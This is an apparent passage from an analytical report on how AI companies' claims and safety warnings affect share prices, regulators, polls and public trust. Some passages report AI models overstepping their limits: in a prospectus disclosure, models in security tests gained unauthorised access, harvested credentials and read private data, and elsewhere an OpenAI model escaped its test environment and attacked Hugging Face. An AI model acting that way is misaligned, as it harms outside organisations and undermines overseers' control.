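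On 27 January 2025, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell about 17 per cent, mainly because the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have built a strong model cheaply. They rose about 9 per cent the next day, recovering less than half of the loss. DeepSeek had released the model a week before the fall, so investors already had the technical facts, which suggests that the share price was wrong at some point. But investors also learned over the weekend before the fall that DeepSeek's app had become hugely popular, which was new information about demand.

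The dotcom name changes are stronger evidence of mispricing, because companies with little Internet business gained as much as the rest. The AI studies show that investors react to news, sometimes strongly, but not that vague claims push prices away from what the companies are worth. Share prices are also a poor measure of whether investors believe the most extreme warnings. An investor who thinks AI might kill everyone has no reason to sell Anthropic and buy a supermarket chain, because both would be worthless if it did.

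### What Anthropic told investors under legal liability

A prospectus exposes a company to more legal risk than a blog post does. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a false or misleading statement of an important fact in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For a misleading post, investors usually have to prove intent or recklessness. Staff at the SEC, the US markets regulator, review the registration document before it takes effect, but they do not vouch for its accuracy, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice to that effect.

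The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Its wording was milder than that of Anthropic's staff. The company wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside Anthropic, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*). Amodei has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

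| Subject | What Anthropic's leaders and staff said in public | What the prospectus contains |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Over 10 per cent within a decade (Hubinger); 10 to 25 per cent (Amodei) | Others and some staff have raised concerns about it |
| Alignment | No plan yet for superintelligence (Hubinger) | The company's ability to measure alignment may decline |
| Slowing down | The industry should slow down (Amodei) | Evaluators now; other steps only across the industry, in Mowshowitz's reading |
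| AI that builds its successors | The law should limit it (Amodei) | Central to the business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading |

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger in its filing to sound like a normal company, while Mills called the filing unusually candid. Mills was comparing it with other companies' filings, and Mowshowitz with what Anthropic says elsewhere. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, had expected Anthropic to translate warnings of extinction into the language of securities law. It pointed out that if the company understated them, its head of alignment science would be publicly contradicting the filing.

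The prospectus is more specific about past incidents. In it, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read a person's private information. The company reported no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

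This pattern makes legal sense because a court can establish whether a model broke into a system, but not whether the chance of extinction is 2 or 20 per cent. US courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possible risk when it has already happened.

The prospectus is written only for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that companies should publish a second one on the risks to everyone else.

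### AI washing

Regulators have acted mainly against claims that were false when the company made them. In March 2024, the SEC announced its first cases over AI washing, the practice of making false or inflated claims to investors or customers about the use or quality of AI. The cases were against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed that it used clients' data and machine learning to pick investments, but it had never built the system. It admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making the claim. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not support the claim. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

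Larger cases followed. In June 2024, the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment company, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million, partly through false claims about its technology. In January 2025, it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that had said its AI system removed the need for people to take orders at drive-through restaurants, although most orders still needed human help. In April 2025, prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. He had told investors that AI completed the purchases, but workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand. The Joonko and Nate cases show that fraud law also applies to private companies.

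These claims were specific enough to check. Investigators could look for Delphia's system, count Presto's human workers and find out how many of Nate's purchases were automatic.

Vague forecasts are much harder to prosecute. American courts treat general optimism, which lawyers call puffery, as something no reasonable investor relies on. The law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors have to show that the speaker did not believe the opinion, or made it misleading by leaving out facts.

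Altman's phrase "near the singularity" would be almost impossible to prosecute under these rules because it states no fact, and investors could not show when it became false. If he had said that a named model completed 90 per cent of a defined set of office tasks without help, investigators could ask OpenAI for the test results. Even a vague forecast could become evidence of fraud if the speaker had dismissed it in an internal message, but investors would usually need a lawsuit or a whistleblower to find that message.

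## Do company claims change what the public believes about AI risk?

Unlike investors, members of the public rarely do anything measurable on the day they hear a claim, so researchers have to ask them what they believe. Polls record people's opinions but don't show what caused them. Experiments can test whether a message changes opinions by randomly assigning who reads it, though differences between the groups can also arise by chance. Most experiments so far have tested news stories and forecasts, not companies' own statements.

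### Experiments on extinction warnings

Critics of the AI industry often argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology but did not otherwise mirror the population.

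One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. The second and third experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

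People who had read the catastrophe headlines rated AI's capability of causing existential harm 0.28 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. That is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point. The third experiment also used a 10-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31, but this could have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold three or four would appear to succeed even if the headlines had no effect.

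Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Readers of the catastrophe headlines rated AI's capability of causing such harms 0.18 points higher in the first experiment, and a smaller rise in the third could have been chance. The best evidence that the headlines distract from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where these readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment, and in the larger third experiment they rated the impact 0.11 points higher. Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

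The phrase "will cause or be capable of causing" mixes two beliefs, so people could give a higher rating because they now think AI is more powerful or because they now think disaster is more likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment, so they added the separate questions. They measured opinions straight after the reading, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, adds that individuals may keep both worries in mind while funders, experts and regulators still shift their attention from one to the other.

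### Newer experiments

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts. Between January and May 2026, 97 of the study's participants read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the answers fit a real change than no change, was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the fear that humans will lose control of AI, the subject of many such warnings. The study compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so some of the change may come from people guessing what the study was for.

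The main part of the experiment tested the effect of describing software in human terms. Another 718 people read about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and purchases. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", for example, while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings on 12 of 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the thirteenth, which asked whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years.

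This result provides some of the audience evidence missing from LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni's argument that loaded technical words feed both hype and panic, and it counts against a large immediate effect. But the texts were neutral explainers, and people who read words like "reasoning" every day for three years may respond differently from people who read them for half an hour.

In March 2024, according to ScienceBlog, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 US adults either no forecast or one that advanced AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that every forecast made people more aware of the risk of automation, but only the 2060 forecast significantly raised their worry about losing jobs. Support for responses such as retraining programmes hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the distant date seemed more credible.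 If they are right, a company that announces an imminent upheaval may worry people less than one that makes a modest claim.

Two further results seem to conflict. After a talk and discussion on extinction risk at Harvard, the median attendee's estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about extinction worked worst, while those about jobs and children worked best. The difference is probably due to the audiences. The 89 people who answered the Harvard survey had chosen to attend, and half of them already put the risk at 50 per cent or more. Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Because the audience was self-selected and there was no comparison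 group, the Harvard survey is weak evidence of how other people would respond.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* that Americans' views shifted when they read a positive or negative account of AI's environmental impact, and that it made little difference whether the account came from a scientist or a journalist. They did not test accounts from companies.

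### The experiment nobody has run

These experiments varied the topic, tone, date, vocabulary or messenger, but none varied how vague a capability claim was, so there is no direct test of whether strategic ambiguity distorts beliefs.

A simple experiment could test whether vague company claims distort people's beliefs about what AI can do. One group would read that a company "basically" has AGI, a second that its system completed 55 of 100 named office tasks, and a third nothing. Everyone would then estimate how many of the 100 tasks the system can do. Because the true figure is known, researchers could measure how accurate each group's estimates were as well as how much the claims changed them.

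Researchers would need to look at trusting and distrustful readers separately, because if Eisenberg was right, a hint may push their guesses in opposite directions. Suppose the two groups are the same size and both guess 50 tasks without any message. After the hint, the trusting readers guess 60 and the distrustful ones 40. The average is still 50, so a researcher who reported only the average would conclude that the hint had no effect, even though it created a 20-task gap between the groups.

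### What the polls show

Polls can at least show whether opinion changed while the companies were making their claims. The most useful polls repeat the same question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives answers going back to 2023, and Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covers a Quinnipiac University poll that repeated a question from a year earlier. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, described Pew's longer series in an interview with Robert Wiblin in September 2025. For the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers surveyed the same people again four months later.

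| Question to US adults | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI do more harm than good? (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Are you more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI? (Pew) | 37% in 2021 | 50% in 2025 |
| Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
| Will AI's impact on the US over ten years be negative? (Annenberg) | 42% in February–March 2026 | 39% in June–July 2026 |
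| Do you oppose new data centres in your area? (Annenberg) | 49% in February–March 2026 | 61% in June–July 2026 |

Pew and Quinnipiac recorded the increases before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so the warnings of that spring and autumn cannot explain them. Earlier claims might, but Gallup's figure fell between 2023 and 2025, when Sam Altman repeatedly hinted at AGI.

The Annenberg survey comes closest to a test of the Mythos warning. The first round of interviews ended on 20 March, six days before the model's name leaked, and the second began ten weeks after the announcement. Of the 1,330 people in the first round, 1,241 took part again. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell by 2.4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 2, so a large rise in pessimism is unlikely. The survey could detect changes in opinion,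 since opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points over the same months. It can't show how many of these people had heard of Mythos.

Pollsters have also asked about the pace of AI development several times in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February, reports that 63 per cent said too quickly, 19 per cent about the right pace and 2 per cent too slowly, while 16 per cent were not sure. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a poll of 2,140 adults for the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted on 24–28 September, shortly after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. In that poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly.

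The two headline figures are almost the same, but the polls are not quite comparable. The AP-NORC answers add up to 99 per cent, which leaves almost no room for people who weren't sure. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75 per cent said too quickly. The polls could therefore show no change or a fall of about ten points. Neither reading is reliable, but neither suggests a surge of alarm.

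Even a single pollster's figures vary. In a YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May, 71 per cent said "too fast". Among Democrats, the figure was 77 per cent, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), but it was 71 per cent when YouGov asked a similar question about three weeks later.

The gap between Republicans and Democrats may have widened. YouGov found Republicans 9 points less likely than Democrats to say AI was moving too fast in May, and 5 points less likely in the later poll. In the AP-NORC poll the gap was 22 points, with Democrats at 76 per cent and Republicans at 54. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that by then President Trump had argued against slowing down for fear of losing ground to China. Some Republicans may have followed him rather than the chief executives, but comparing polls from two pollsters with different methods can't show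 whether they did.

In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published six days after Amodei's essay, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development but not stop it. Like the AP-NORC poll, it had no matching question from the week before the warnings.

Opinion outside the United States is more favourable. According to Stanford University data cited by Axios, the share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025. In a survey of 1,026 people in Sweden, the public thought transformative AI unlikely, contrary to the forecasts of both catastrophists and enthusiasts (*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025)). The best-known claims come from a few American companies and reach most countries. If they were the main influence on opinion, we would expect American and global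 trends to be more alike, although Americans probably hear more of these claims.

### What people mean when they call extinction likely

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27 per cent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

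These three figures suggest that voters who say AI will probably end humanity are hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority. If 27 per cent thought extinction likely and 25 per cent thought so without ranking AI in their top two, only about 2 per cent did both, or roughly 7 per cent of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about 4 in 73 ranked AI in their top two, or 5 to 6 per cent. Because the published figures are rounded, the two rates could be equal.

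According to Jain, the danger stays theoretical until voters see it in their own lives. They may also doubt that a politician could do anything about it, or be thinking of a distant future. Some people probably use the question to express a general dislike of AI. People can also answer a pollster carelessly without consequence. Ranking issues is harder, because putting AI in the top two means leaving out the cost of living or health care.

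Asking whether extinction is "likely" is also a poor way to measure concern. With his estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, Amodei would have to tell The Argument's pollsters that extinction was unlikely, and they would count him with the 73 per cent. The Harvard survey asked for a percentage instead, but its question was about advanced AI "developed unimpeded". Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70 per cent and still think the actual risk is small.

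Stated beliefs are therefore better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of how large a risk people perceive. If the same people answer the same question differently a few months later, something has probably changed. But comparing the 27 per cent with Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent doesn't show that the public is more frightened than the experts, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is a probability.

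### Do people think AI is exaggerated?

Yam told Wiblin that 21 per cent of Americans thought AI was being made a bigger deal than it really is, 36 per cent thought people described it about right, and another 36 per cent thought it was being made a smaller deal than it is. Yam had expected more people to feel saturated. If the public saw most claims about AI as hype, one would expect more people to say that it gets too much attention.

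The question is about AI in general, not what companies say about it. A person who thinks chatbots are overrated but the threat to children's learning is underrated has no obvious answer. The 36 per cent who say "smaller deal" could be thinking of benefits or dangers. Still, the figures show that the public did not dismiss the whole subject as hype in 2025.

Americans are more suspicious of the companies' aims. In May 2026, 78 per cent told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power, and the same share said the companies were doing so to replace human workers. But 71 per cent thought the companies were trying to encourage scientific and medical advances, so many people must hold both views.

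### Why a rise after a warning proves little

If a poll had found concern five points higher in late September than in August, sampling error alone could account for much of the rise. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of plus or minus 2.9 points, so the margin on the difference between two such polls is about 4.1. The events behind a warning can also worry people directly. Someone who read about the attack on Hugging Face, for example, could have become worried without hearing of Amodei's essay. News organisations also tend to commission polls on AI when it is already in the headlines.

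Personal experience is another possible cause, though its effect may vary. In the summer Annenberg survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. Either using AI reassures people or people who dislike it avoid it. In Pew's data, however, 42 per cent of workers who use AI expect fewer job opportunities, compared with 30 per cent of other workers. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that concern was also associated with gender, trust in science and a general preference for caution over unrestricted innovation. These traits change slowly, so they are better at explaining who worries than why worry rose.

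Fear for jobs did rise. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans in 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62 to 75 per cent. By contrast, the majority that CBS News found in May had held for a year. Job fears are partly connected to company claims, because executives have predicted large job losses. A claim may make someone fear for their job without changing what they think about extinction.

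Some of the hostility has little to do with what AI can do. Axios lists electricity bills, environmental damage and the wealthy getting richer among people's complaints, and the 12-point rise in the Annenberg survey was about buildings in their own area. A pollster who asks for an overall view of AI will record all of this as negative opinion.

News and films also influence how people think about AI risk. Yam said that a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words brought up *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A Minnesota truck driver whom the AP interviewed in September also mentioned *The Terminator*, after saying that his main worry was his job. Decades-old films can't explain a rise over the past year, but they may explain why an extinction warning sounds familiar to people who know nothing about the company behind it.

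Pollsters could separate the effect of a warning from some of these causes if, by luck or planning, they ran surveys just before and just after it. Annenberg interviewed 652 people between 16 and 28 June and another 668 between 7 and 19 July. A warning published between the two surveys could have reached only the second group, so if both groups are fair samples of the country, comparing their answers could show its effect. With groups this size, only a difference of about seven percentage points or more would stand out from chance, and any other big story in the same nine days would spoil the comparison.

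## Does the public dismiss AI companies' safety warnings as marketing?

Most Americans do not seem to dismiss the warnings as marketing. Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say. Another 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing to make the leaders' products appear more powerful or important. About a quarter chose neither answer.

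Public First also asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent chose "almost certain", 20 per cent "significant" and 26 per cent "moderate". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. Its headline overstates these answers, since someone who calls a risk moderate may not be terrified of it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues when another pollster asked 1,502 registered voters that month what they cared about.

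People had to choose between two answers to the marketing question, although both can be true. A chief executive may believe a warning and also know that it makes the product sound impressive, so the 26 per cent probably leaves out some people who see both motives. The question was also about extinction, so the answers can't show whether people believed a narrower warning, such as Anthropic's claim in April that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release.

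Some people are worried without believing that the warnings are sincere. If 63 per cent of adults saw at least a moderate risk and about half thought the leaders were sincere, then at least about 13 per cent saw that risk without saying the leaders were sincere.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, shows a much larger group who are concerned about AI but distrust the leaders of AI companies. In it, 38 per cent of adults were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 3 per cent had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 21 per cent had some, while 29 per cent had not so much and 45 per cent had none. Since 73 per cent were concerned and 74 per cent had little or no trust, at least 47 per cent of Americans must be in both groups.

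### Why people share the worry but distrust the speaker

Distrust of AI companies can be a reason to worry about AI, because people who think the companies are reckless or care only about profit have more to fear from a powerful system in their hands. When Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm by themselves, 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents. Many of the 52 per cent may count AI companies among those humans, although the question did not mention companies.

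People also have reasons to worry that don't depend on believing a chief executive, so the 73 per cent doesn't prove that the September warnings worked. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 per cent in March, which suggests that the warnings changed little.

Americans seem to distrust good news from technology leaders more than bad news. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports a March 2026 survey of 2,716 people by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm whose work includes testing Democratic campaign messages. When government and technology leaders say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, 26 per cent of respondents trust the statement and 67 per cent distrust it. A promise that AI would bring economic gains for everyone did somewhat better, with 36 per cent trusting it and 56 per cent distrusting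 it.

The comparison with Politico's 26 per cent is rough, because Blue Rose asked about jobs and included politicians among the speakers. People may also distrust a reassurance because they think it is mistaken rather than insincere. Still, if people disbelieved everything the industry told them, about two-thirds should have rejected the extinction warnings too.

People who distrust the companies tend to want somebody else to check them. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. In one of the surveys compiled by the campaign group Public Citizen, 72 per cent said that independent experts should run the safety tests. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a national survey from 2023, found that people with more trust in AI companies were less likely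 to support restrictions on AI. The survey measured both attitudes at the same time, so it can't show whether trust reduces support for restrictions or some broader outlook produces both.

### The arithmetic of discounting

People discount a message when they give it less weight because of the motive they attribute to its source. How much less weight they give it depends on how likely the source would be to send the same message if it were false.

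Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new AI system is seriously dangerous. The listener also thinks that the company would warn the public 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because warnings attract attention and investors. Now imagine 1,000 such systems, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 are not. The company warns about 180 of the dangerous ones and 480 of the harmless ones, or 660 in all, so

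chance of danger after a warning = 180 / 660 = 27 per cent.

An independent testing body with nothing to sell might warn 70 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. It would warn about 140 dangerous systems and 80 harmless ones, so

chance of danger after a warning = 140 / 220 = 64 per cent.

The independent body misses more real dangers than the company does, but its warning is much stronger evidence because it rarely gives false alarms. The strength of the evidence depends on how often each source warns when there is a danger, divided by how often it warns when there is none. This ratio is 1.5 for the company and 7 for the independent body.

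| How the listener sees the speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief if there is no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Independent body | 70% | 10% | 64% | 8% |
| Company that loses from warning | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |
| Company that always warns | 100% | 100% | 20% | Never happens |

The listener in the last row thinks the warnings are pure marketing, so a warning should leave their estimate at 20 per cent. An advertisement that would have appeared anyway is not evidence in either direction, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that there is no danger. A warning should lower the listener's estimate only if companies warn more often when the danger is not real, which could happen if a company with an unimpressive system had more need to make it sound formidable. If companies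 warned about 60 per cent of dangerous systems and 90 per cent of harmless ones, a warning would reduce the estimate from 20 to 14 per cent.

People who agree about the facts can therefore react to the same warning very differently. A listener who thinks companies usually play down danger, as Blue Rose's respondents seem to, should be closer to the third row and find a warning alarming. A listener who thinks companies play up danger should be closer to the first row. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes incentives to do both. Portraying AI as dangerous supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps them raise money, but it also frightens the consumers they want as customers.

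Warnings from several companies count as separate evidence only if each company decides independently whether to warn. If four companies with the rates in the first row warned independently, the listener's estimate should rise from 20 to 56 per cent. When the heads of the big laboratories endorsed Amodei's call within nine hours, they were responding to each other and may have shared the same motives, so a listener should treat their statements as little more evidence than a single warning.

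Politico's question measured whether people think the warnings are sincere, but a sincere warning can still be uninformative. Someone may think that Amodei believes every word but would have believed it whatever his company's systems could do, because people who fear AI are the ones who set up laboratories devoted to safety. That person would learn almost nothing from the warning, so the 26 per cent who answered "marketing" are not the only people with a reason to discount it.

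### Experiments on suspect motives

Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, an article saying that an atomic submarine was already feasible was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the share of readers who shifted towards the article's position, minus the share who shifted away from it, was about 23 per cent for trustworthy sources and about 7 per cent for untrustworthy ones. Readers remembered the articles equally well in both cases, so suspicion made them less likely to accept the message but didn't stop them from taking it in.

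Four weeks later the gap had gone. Readers of the trusted sources had drifted back towards their earlier views, and readers of the suspect ones had moved towards the position they had resisted, apparently because they no longer connected the argument with its source. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect. Seven later attempts to reproduce it failed, but Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues found in 1988 that it appears fairly reliably if people learn that the source is suspect after they have taken in the message. Some readers probably see an alarming headline about an AI company's warning before they hear about the company's share sale, but no one has tested whether their suspicion fades.

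A speaker people distrust can still be persuasive when arguing against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Participants read an argument that prosecutors should have either more power or less, which they believed came from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had almost no influence when he argued for less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

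In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had students read a speech that took the environmentalists' side in a dispute over a polluting company. Beforehand, the students learned about either the speaker's background or the audience, which was friendly to business or to the environment. The speech was more persuasive when it contradicted the students' expectations, as when the speaker had a background in business or was addressing a business audience.

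Eagly and colleagues separated two suspicions a listener may have about a speaker. The speaker may be unwilling to report what they believe, because of the audience or some other pressure, or their background may give them a one-sided view of the facts. Politico's question covers only the first suspicion. Jacob Coxon removed much of the doubt about his willingness to speak honestly by giving up his Anthropic equity, but the doubt about a one-sided view remained because he had worked among people who think that AI might kill everyone.

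An AI executive who warns about AI resembles the criminal arguing for stronger prosecutors only if listeners believe the warning hurts the company. Listeners who think it attracts investors, or leads to rules that keep out smaller rivals, will see the executive as arguing out of self-interest. These experiments cannot settle whether those listeners are right, which depends on what the companies gain and lose. Each experiment used a speaker whose interests were obvious.

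The effect of a speaker's credibility also depends on what listeners already think. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, report two experiments in which a highly credible source helped, hindered or made no difference, depending on people's prior opinions. They argue that people who already agree think of their own supporting arguments, and do so more actively when the speaker seems unreliable and the case needs support, while people who disagree think of objections, which a credible speaker discourages. If this applies to AI, a warning from a distrusted chief executive may work quite well on people who are already worried and badly on those who aren't.

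People also rely more on their impression of the speaker when they care less about the topic. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), students who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, whether or not they liked the speaker. Students who expected to discuss something else were influenced by the speaker's likability but not by the number of arguments. The study tested likability rather than honesty of motive, so it applies only loosely to AI companies' warnings. But if most voters rank AI low among their concerns, many of them will judge a warning by who gave it rather than by the evidence behind it.

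### Message tests with and without the chief executives

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested small groups' reactions to warnings that cited AI leaders (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. Engagious held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

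In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious dropped the three names and described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and wrote that people no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

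This fits the idea that people discount claims a commercial motive could explain. A chief executive's opinion may come from such a motive, but that motive can't easily explain a break-in at another company. The evidence is still thin. Engagious published no scores for the two versions, and it changed other parts of the script, including an argument that AI makes people dumber. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some doubters less skeptical. Engagious set out to find a persuasive case for safety rules. Participants heard the story from a researcher and had no chance to check it.

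Conservatives resisted the three names but did not oppose safety measures. In the first round, participants supported all six policies on offer whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. They did not prefer optimism from the industry either, and many did not believe a rival script that promised great gains in health, food production and the economy.

Nobody seems to have run the simplest version of this test, which would show large random groups the same warning but vary whether it was attributed to an AI company, a government laboratory, a university or nobody. If the warning changed beliefs less when attributed to the company than to the university, the difference would measure how much less weight people give to the company's warning. Another group could be told that the company was about to sell shares, to show how much the financial motive matters apart from the company's name.

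### What companies lose by warning

In *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003), Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier told people about a company's good works and varied the motive the company gave. People thought worst of the company when it claimed to act only for the public although it was plainly going to benefit too. When the company admitted the benefit, most of this effect disappeared. An AI developer might therefore lose less trust by saying that a delayed release also suits its business than by presenting the delay as a sacrifice.

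*The Determinants of Trust and Credibility in Environmental Risk Communication* (Richard Peters, Vincent Covello and David McCallum, 1997) surveyed how people judge sources of information about environmental hazards. Industry's credibility rose most when people thought companies showed concern and care, and citizen groups' credibility rose most when people thought they were knowledgeable. Each gained most from the quality people did not expect of it. This is some support for the view that a company can win trust by warning against its own product, at least while the warning still surprises people.

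Warnings may lower trust in a product even if they improve the company's reputation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about chatbots that answer health questions in a study of 500 people. The 384 who saw some form of structured risk information rated their trust in the chatbots at 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.13 for the 116 who saw none, a moderate difference of nearly half a standard deviation. The warnings did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. These warnings concerned everyday errors in medical advice, though, and an extinction warning may work differently.

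Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that Anthropic's talk of safety makes the whole industry look unsafe. By the 1930s, airlines kept mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work out of their advertisements, because each might make a passenger think of a crash. Pan Am advertised its security in the 1980s, amid threats against transatlantic flights, until a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988. The industry then stopped using the word "safe" in its advertising. Amodei had replied to similar criticism on X that the public dislikes AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, not because of the warnings.

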